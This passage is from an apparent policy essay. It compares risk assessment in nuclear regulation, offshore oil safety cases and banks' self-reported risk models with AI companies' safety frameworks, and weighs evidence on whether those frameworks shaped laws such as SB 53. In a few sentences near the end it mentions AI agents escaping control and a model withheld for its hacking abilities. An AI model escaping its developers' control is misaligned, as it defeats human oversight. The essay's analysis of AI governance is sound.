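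It is hard to show that risk assessment made reactors safer. A 1990 NRC study of five plants used 15 more years of data than WASH-1400 and estimated lower risks, but this was an improved calculation rather than a record of safer operation. No American power reactor has suffered core damage since 1979, over roughly 4,500 reactor-years. By the 3/n rule, this rules out only average rates above about 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year, so it cannot confirm that reactors meet the goal of 1 in 10,000. Operator training also improved greatly after the 1979 accident, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of risk assessment.

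### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited the platform the month before and missed several obvious faults. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found their inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", the Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported.

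Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. One was to move responsibility for safety from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The department also oversaw production, and Energy Voice notes that some people had seen its two roles as a conflict of interest. Cullen also recommended that every installation be required to have a safety case accepted by the regulator.

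Since 1984, British regulations had required something similar from hazardous plants on land, but it took the disaster to extend the requirement offshore. Barrell (1992), who ran HSE's offshore division, wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that a major accident is often needed before legislators notice the gaps in existing rules.

The government made the regulations in November 1992, and they came into force the following May. From 30 November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, it was illegal to operate an installation without an accepted safety case.

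Operators wrote the safety cases, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) read them and could refuse them. By March 1995 it had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before it would accept a case, and 575 that might prevent acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of the issues, about 45% concerned engineering and 40% the analysis of hazards and risks. Some issues led to new equipment or better fire protection on escape routes. HSE also thought operators worked more carefully because they knew somebody would check their work, though it could not measure this.

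In the evaluation, expected deaths across 13 installations fell from 4 a year before the improvements listed in the safety cases to 1.19 after them, a reduction of about 70%. But the operators made these estimates themselves, partly for work they had not yet finished, and HSE chose cases that contained enough figures to compare. Three old platforms account for 82% of the reduction, and the other ten together account for about half a death a year.

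HSE was also cautious about crediting the regulations. In a survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report, and some managers thought the shock of the disaster had had more effect than any rule. Companies had often started work before the regulations existed because they expected them. Compliance had cost an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, and some in the industry complained of excessive paperwork with no real gain in safety.

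No British platform has had a comparable disaster since, but such disasters were very rare before 1988 too, so this is limited evidence. The physical changes that HSE obtained by refusing to accept safety cases without them are better evidence.

### Banks' own models

Bank regulators adopted banks' own methods of measuring risk without a disaster to prompt them. Banks must hold *capital*, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, but they generally want to hold less of it because it is expensive. In April 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centres, proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks need against trading losses. Banks objected that their own models were far more accurate and that running the formula alongside them would be wasteful.

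Before deciding whether to accept banks' own risk models, the Basel Committee asked 15 banks to run the same portfolio of about 350 positions through theirs. The results varied widely. Even after the Committee allowed for misunderstandings and different ways of handling options, only slightly more than half were reasonably close together, according to its *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995). The Committee found this reassuring enough to accept the models under certain conditions.

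The models estimate *value at risk*, a loss that a bank should rarely exceed. The Committee set the standard at a loss that the bank would exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. Banks had to use at least a year of price data and hold at least three times their average estimate as capital. They also had to compare their estimates with their actual losses. A bank whose losses exceeded its estimates too often would face a higher multiplier, which the final rules capped at four. American Banker's *Basel Committee Drops Formula Approach to Weighing Market Risk* quotes an industry representative who called the new proposal "a great step forward". The rules applied from the end of 1997, less than five years after the first draft. From 2007, Basel II let banks use their own models for losses on loans as well.

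Even after the penalty, a bank that understated its risk could hold less capital than an honest one. Suppose an honest bank estimates its value at risk at $10 million and holds three times that, or $30 million. If it reports $5 million instead, it needs only $15 million. If regulators catch it and raise the multiplier to four, it still needs only $20 million until someone makes it change the model. Supervisors could also forbid the model, but only after they noticed the problem.

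Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, looked for this behaviour in large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's daily risk estimate is accurate, its losses should exceed that estimate on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 times a quarter. From 2002 to 2006, losses exceeded the estimates only 0.09 times a quarter, so the models looked too cautious. During the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, the figure rose to 1.52.

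Volatile markets can push losses above even honest estimates, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its estimates 1.17 more times in the next quarter, about twice the sample's average rate. Banks' estimates were thus less reliable when they had less capital to absorb losses. The number of these failures also varied with the penalties for them. A bank with four failures in a year had a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which brought closer scrutiny, while a bank that had just passed that threshold had less to lose. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many failures in the next quarter as banks just below it.

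Loans show the same problem. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically under-reported the risk of their loans, and that those with more to gain did so more. An earlier version of the study put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, so loans with a predicted default rate of 2% might really default at 2.5% to 3%. The banks charged more interest on loans assessed with the new models, although the models rated them as less risky. This suggests that the people setting interest rates had a more accurate view of the risk than the regulator was given. In the United States, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent to the same borrower in the same deal, and found that those with less capital reported lower risk.

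Supervisors do check the models, and banks have had to hold more capital as a result. *Severity over quantity*, a European Central Bank working paper by Beyer and Kund, counts 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 after which the supervisor imposed higher requirements until the bank fixed its model. The extra capital came to at least €10 billion, while the central bank's fines over the same period totalled €44.3 million. In defence of the models, Beyer and Kund point out that many do not understate risk, that banks relying more on models tend to disclose better data, and that much of the critical research concerns rules that have since changed.

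In *Basel III* (December 2017), the Basel Committee acknowledged "a worrying degree of variability" in banks' calculations, roughly as its own test had found 23 years earlier. It restricted banks' models and added an *output floor*, which stops a bank's total risk figure from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give.

The output floor may not survive intact. It applies in full in the EU only from 2033, when it would raise banks' risk charges by 8% on average (Walker, 2025, *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*). Wilkes reports that the United States has rejected it, which leaves the EU with an awkward choice (2026, *Europe's next chore*). One option is to make the temporary relief permanent (Walker, 2026, *Rewriting the output floor*).

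### When the regulated firm does the assessing

| | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the method | The regulator, with an outside academic | Government set the duty; operators write each case | Banks, within limits set by supervisors |
| What came before adoption | A senator's request, then Three Mile Island | Piper Alpha | Objections from banks |
| Time to become binding | 13 years from the study to the power-loss rule | 4 years from the disaster to the regulations, 7 to full force | Under 5 years from the first proposal |
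| Who checks | The NRC and outside panels | HSE | Bank supervisors |
| Evidence of better outcomes | Consistent with improvement, but thin | Real physical changes; deaths avoided are estimates | Poor for the models; too early for the floor |

Accidents clearly helped risk assessment enter law in nuclear power and offshore oil, but the methods already existed. WASH-1400 was more than three years old at the time of Three Mile Island, and hazardous plants on land had been under similar rules for about four years when Piper Alpha burned. Each accident gave officials a reason to use these methods, which would have been much less useful to them if untested or unfinished. Banking shows that an accident isn't necessary when the firms themselves want the change, though a method that spreads because it saves firms money deserves more suspicion.

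Offshore operators and banks both wrote their own risk assessments, but the offshore results look better. One likely reason is that a bank could hold less capital as soon as it reported less risk, while an oil company still had to satisfy HSE, which could ask about a particular firewall. The oil company would also lose its own platform in a fire, whereas a failing bank can pass much of its loss to others. Part of the difference may be an illusion, because researchers could compare banks' estimates with their losses every day, and nobody could do that for platform disasters.

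AI developers are closer to the banks in this respect. A lower risk rating lets a developer spend less on safeguards and release a model earlier, a temptation Anthropic saw in its old policy. Most of the harm from a mistake would fall on other people.

Two of the banking regulators' tools could be useful for AI. One is the floor, which would be a set of safeguards that every frontier model must have, however safe its developer rates it. OpenAI's fixed safety reviews work this way, but OpenAI adopted them voluntarily. The other is the 1994 test. If several evaluators assessed the same model separately, the spread of their results would show how far to trust any single assessment. Regulators would have to take a wide spread more seriously than the Basel Committee did.

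### Where the comparison with AI may mislead

AI changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. A reactor runs for decades, so a rule that arrives 13 years late still protects people who live near it. Full enforcement of the offshore rules came seven years after Piper Alpha. Seven years before late 2026, OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page of a story. Legislators may also move faster on AI than they did in the older cases. California passed SB 53 without waiting for a catastrophe, and its governor's advisers proposed emergency shutdown powers four months after the Hugging Face breach.

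Banks can test their risk models against every trading day, but AI developers lack comparable operating data. Nuclear power was closer to AI's position in 1972, when many specialists thought there were too few data to attempt WASH-1400. Their doubts about the numbers were largely right, but the study still found dangers that engineers had neglected. An AI risk assessment might do the same, even if its probabilities are unreliable. However, reactor engineers then had decades to collect failure records on pumps and valves that changed little, and AI developers probably won't have that long to study systems that stay the same.

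The older methods also depended on a regulator with specialist staff and the power to refuse approval. In nuclear power and offshore oil, governments first had to move safety regulation out of a body that also promoted or oversaw production. The EU's AI Office has comparable powers on paper, though only since August 2026. None of the American state laws lets an agency reject a developer's framework as HSE can reject a safety case. If a state copied the offshore rules without creating such an agency, developers would submit documents that nobody had the power to reject.

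## Judging whether the frameworks changed policy

Just over two years after Anthropic published the first company framework, California, New York and the European Union all had rules that resembled it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the principles behind voluntary standards, including its own, had "helped to inform" all three. Williams and Freund made the stronger claim that company frameworks had "served as a foundation" for the same laws. Neither Anthropic nor Williams and Freund explain what the laws would have looked like without the frameworks.

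Suppose a town's swimming pool hires a second lifeguard, and two years later the county requires one at every pool. The county may have copied the town. But the same safety consultant may have advised both, a drowning elsewhere may have alarmed the county, or pool owners may have blocked every proposed rule except the one they already followed. All four explanations lead to the same rule, so comparing it with the town's practice cannot show which is right.

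### Tests of influence

A framework has influenced policy if, without it, some change would not have happened or would have taken a different form. Legislators might take up a subject they would have ignored, a law might be worded differently, companies might be required to do more than they already did, or officials and developers might behave differently. A law can copy a framework closely without changing anyone's conduct, so it matters which kind of influence someone is claiming.

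| Test | What would support the claim | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The framework appeared before the drafters settled the text | A third factor may have prompted both |
| Shared wording | The law repeats unusual phrases, figures or mistakes | Both may draw on another document |
| Documented contact | Letters, meetings or marked-up drafts link the two | Access does not show that anyone changed their mind |
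| What would have happened otherwise | A similar legislature without the framework acted differently | No two legislatures are alike |
| Cases where nothing followed | There are few places with frameworks but no policy | People mostly study the places that passed a law |

Software can help with the wording test. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores how strongly a proposal emphasises goals such as safety or national security. Comparing scores can show that two texts have similar priorities, but not whether either author read the other's work.

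### Agendas and legal texts

There is little evidence that company frameworks put frontier AI on the agenda. According to CSIS, safety was already a leading concern in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. When Anthropic published its policy that year, OpenAI was calling for governments to license powerful models, the EU was hurrying to add generative models to its AI Act, and governments were about to hold their first AI safety summit.

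The dates also weaken part of the European claim. The frameworks cannot explain much of the Act itself, because EU negotiators were working on its rules for frontier models in the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic was the only company with a framework. The frameworks are more likely to have influenced the code of practice, which follows their structure closely. Its drafters finished in July 2025, when twelve frameworks were public.

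The best evidence on whether the frameworks influenced SB 53 is in the law itself. In its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made frontier AI frameworks "an industry best practice", but adds that some developers don't report consistently or fully enough. California's legislators therefore knew about the frameworks and meant to make them compulsory. The finding was also politically useful, because it is hard to call a requirement burdensome when the largest companies already meet it.

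Some of the vocabulary supports the same conclusion. SB 53 at first required "safety and security protocols", much as SB 1047 had. Late amendments renamed them "frontier AI frameworks", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records. The Frontier Model Forum had used that name in a report title three months earlier.

The figures in the laws mostly came from sources other than company frameworks. CSIS traces the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order, whereas company frameworks mainly define danger by what a model can do. Anthropic proposed in July 2025 that rules cover developers with about $100 million in revenue. An earlier version of SB 53 had the same cut-off, but legislators raised it to $500 million. xAI's framework and early versions of RAISE both referred to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage,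 but the match alone does not show who copied whom.

The official account of the bill's origins does not credit the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report by Governor Newsom's expert commission as the bill's inspirations. Tech Policy Press' *California signed a landmark AI safety law what to know about SB53* adds that Senator Wiener's office changed the bill to "more closely align" with that report. The frameworks could still have had an indirect effect. SB 1047 had turned their if-then commitments into legal duties, and the commission's report emphasised alignment with leading safety practices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Such an effect is harder to establish, because other people could have reshaped the idea at each stage.

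Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. In a letter to the committee, it argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. The endorsement probably helped the bill pass. It came too late to shape those amendments, though earlier private conversations might have done so.

California would probably have passed some kind of law without the frameworks, since SB 1047 had already shown that the legislature wanted one. That law might well have required a written safety plan too, as regulators of offshore oil do. The frameworks more likely affected who writes the plan and how much freedom they have. They may even have weakened the law, because licensing was a serious proposal in 2023 and the frameworks gave legislators a milder option that companies had already shown they could accept.

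### New duties and changed conduct

The case for influence is weaker on duties that go beyond existing practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. A voluntary document could not provide the law's main additions, such as incident reports to the state and fines for ignoring a framework. American legislators did not adopt the companies' strictest promises. In several frameworks, companies promised to halt work on a model if its safeguards were not ready, but no American state has enacted that duty.

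Anthropic can make a stronger case that its framework changed what AI companies do than that it changed what governments do. It says the framework pushed it to build the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and it notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. But influence on other developers is only the first step towards influence on government policy.

The laws have not obviously increased the number of companies with frameworks, which Zhu still put at twelve in September 2026. This is partly because the laws cover few companies that had not already published one.

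At the federal level, the United States is the clearest case of a country with frameworks but no law. Most of the twelve developers are American, and some of their frameworks date from 2023, but Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would build agreement about the risks, but it says this mostly "did not play out in practice". It also acknowledged that government had acted slowly and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Because a company has an incentive to exaggerate its influence, these admissions deserve more weight than Anthropic's claim to have informed SB 53.

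### The same people on every project

CSIS explains the resemblance between laws and frameworks as "coevolution". It says the rules and frameworks developed side by side from autumn 2023 to 2025 because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, shortly after the veto, began chairing the group drafting the European code's rules on technical safeguards. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of another of the code's groups and co-wrote the California commission's report.

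Many of the same civil society organisations took part in both places, some funded by the same philanthropists, and the same few companies commented on everything. State legislators also coordinated their bills.

Overlap on this scale could produce similar texts even if no legislator had read a company's framework. But the frameworks may still have had an influence, because people who move between projects take documents with them. CSIS shows that ideas could spread easily, but it does not show which ideas spread or where they came from. The overlap also does not explain why the European rules cover more models and more dangers than the American ones, a difference that presumably reflects local politics.

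### Industry resistance as a filter

Resistance from companies could also make laws resemble frameworks without any copying. Suppose legislators propose ten duties, and companies already perform four of them. If the companies defeat the other six, the finished law will look like a copy of a company's policy. Carvão and colleagues recount an older version of this idea from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the firms it regulates, because they have more at stake than the public does.

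SB 53 fits this explanation well. The committee's analysis lists thirteen ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, which helps explain why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach the following summer.

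Companies do not always win, as the compulsory audits in Illinois show. Frameworks may also weaken companies' resistance, because a company that already publishes one can hardly argue that it can't afford to. If so, the frameworks helped determine which duties could pass, even if nobody modeled the legislation on them.

CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a version that companies would tolerate, RAISE and a Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it. The American laws are therefore not independent evidence, and citing SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as three successes for company frameworks largely counts SB 53 three times.

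### Mythos and the summer of 2026

Much of what governments did in 2026 can be explained by events that year, but those events came too late to explain SB 53, the European code, or most of RAISE. The Trump administration had been trying to block state AI laws, but after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April because of the model's hacking abilities, the White House briefly considered requiring government review before models are released.

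The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Even so, the government's AI testing centre signed agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

One model changed White House policy more in two months than published frameworks had in more than two years. Escapes by AI agents that summer had a similar effect in California, where the governor's advisers soon proposed an emergency shutdown power.

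The frameworks may still have played a part. CSIS notes that withholding Mythos was consistent with the commitments companies made in Seoul, and testing for dangerous abilities is central to most frameworks. Without such tests, officials might have learned about the model's abilities much later. Three Mile Island similarly gave regulators a reason to use a method that already existed. But Anthropic might have tested and withheld Mythos without any written policy, so the frameworks' influence remains a conjecture.

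### How laws changed the frameworks

Influence in the other direction is much easier to prove, because the companies acknowledge it. OpenAI states that it designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws, including SB 53. The result differs from its voluntary framework in ways that match those laws:

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Likely legal source |
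|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | SB 53 |
| Manipulation | Removed | Included | EU code |
| Loss of control | Mostly a subject for research | Three tiers, most of them exploratory | SB 53 and the EU code |

The change on manipulation is particularly good evidence because OpenAI had publicly decided that the subject did not belong in its framework. Thirteen months later it included manipulation in the new document, and the obvious reason is that the European code names it as a systemic risk. OpenAI's practice may have changed much less. The company has written no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory. It still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, as it did when it dropped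 the category.

OpenAI also drew most of the legal document from material it already had. The middle tier for cyberattacks, for example, repeats the Preparedness Framework's language about removing bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations". OpenAI took the figure of 50 people from SB 53 but mentions only deaths, whereas the law also counts serious injuries. An incident that killed ten people and badly injured 200 would meet the law's figure but not OpenAI's, though the company's wording allows for other kinds of severe harm.

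Anthropic published its compliance document, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the plan covers cyberattacks and nuclear risks. Two months later, Anthropic removed both subjects from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the law seems to have kept them in the compliance document.

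SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from using the same revision to weaken its promise to pause. Yet the company's letter supporting the bill had warned that without such a law, developers could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes.

METR now offers developers a template based mainly on the law, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its key marks which passages derive from the EU rules, from SB 53, or from neither. The August version drew mainly on the European code, and the November version added SB 53. METR says it does not believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, or that it is what METR would recommend if there were no regulation.

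Anyone comparing company frameworks with SB 53 now has to check the frameworks' dates. A framework from 2026 may match the law because the company copied it. Only versions from before the summer of 2025 can support the claim that frameworks shaped the law.

### Experiments on research and policy

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers randomly choose who receives the information. The best example is *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), a study of local government in Brazil. The researchers worked with a national association of municipalities that was holding a convention for newly elected mayors. They invited 881 of the study's 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session and used the other 937 as a comparison group.

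The session presented research on a simple policy of sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. Earlier trials had found that such letters work, and the presenter gave the mayors estimates of how well. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

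In the comparison group, 32% did. Attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points, or roughly a third. Mayors who chose to attend may have been keener on new ideas to begin with, so Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not. The difference was about 4 points, which they adjusted for the share of invited mayors who came to get the 10-point estimate.

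The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. But tax officials, who had less reason than the mayors to please the researchers, reported almost the same effect.

The experiment shows that giving political leaders research can change what governments do, but not that the findings were essential. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well.

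The conditions were also about as favourable as they could be. The letters were cheap and uncontroversial, trials had shown that they worked, and a mayor could adopt them without winning a vote against organised opponents. By contrast, a law on frontier AI imposes costs on powerful companies, needs a majority and a governor's signature, and rests on safeguards whose effect on catastrophic risk nobody has measured. The 10-point figure is therefore no guide to how much a company framework changes legislation.

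Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, ran an experiment on how American state legislators respond to material about AI policy. Compared with a control group, expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Ethical arguments engaged them as much as economic ones, regardless of party, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). The results suggest that a vivid incident can attract at least as much attention as a technical document. But the experiment measured attention, which doesn't always lead to a change in law.

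No study isolates the effect of AI safety frameworks on legislation. Nobody gave the frameworks to some legislatures and withheld them from others, and it is too late to do so now that they are public. A narrower experiment is still possible. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, randomly gave state legislators research on pending proposals, and researchers could do the same with briefings on safety frameworks.

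For laws already passed, the most useful evidence would be the drafting history of particular clauses. Dated drafts, letters from companies and interviews with legislators' staff could show who proposed a clause, what document they consulted, and what they would have written without that document.
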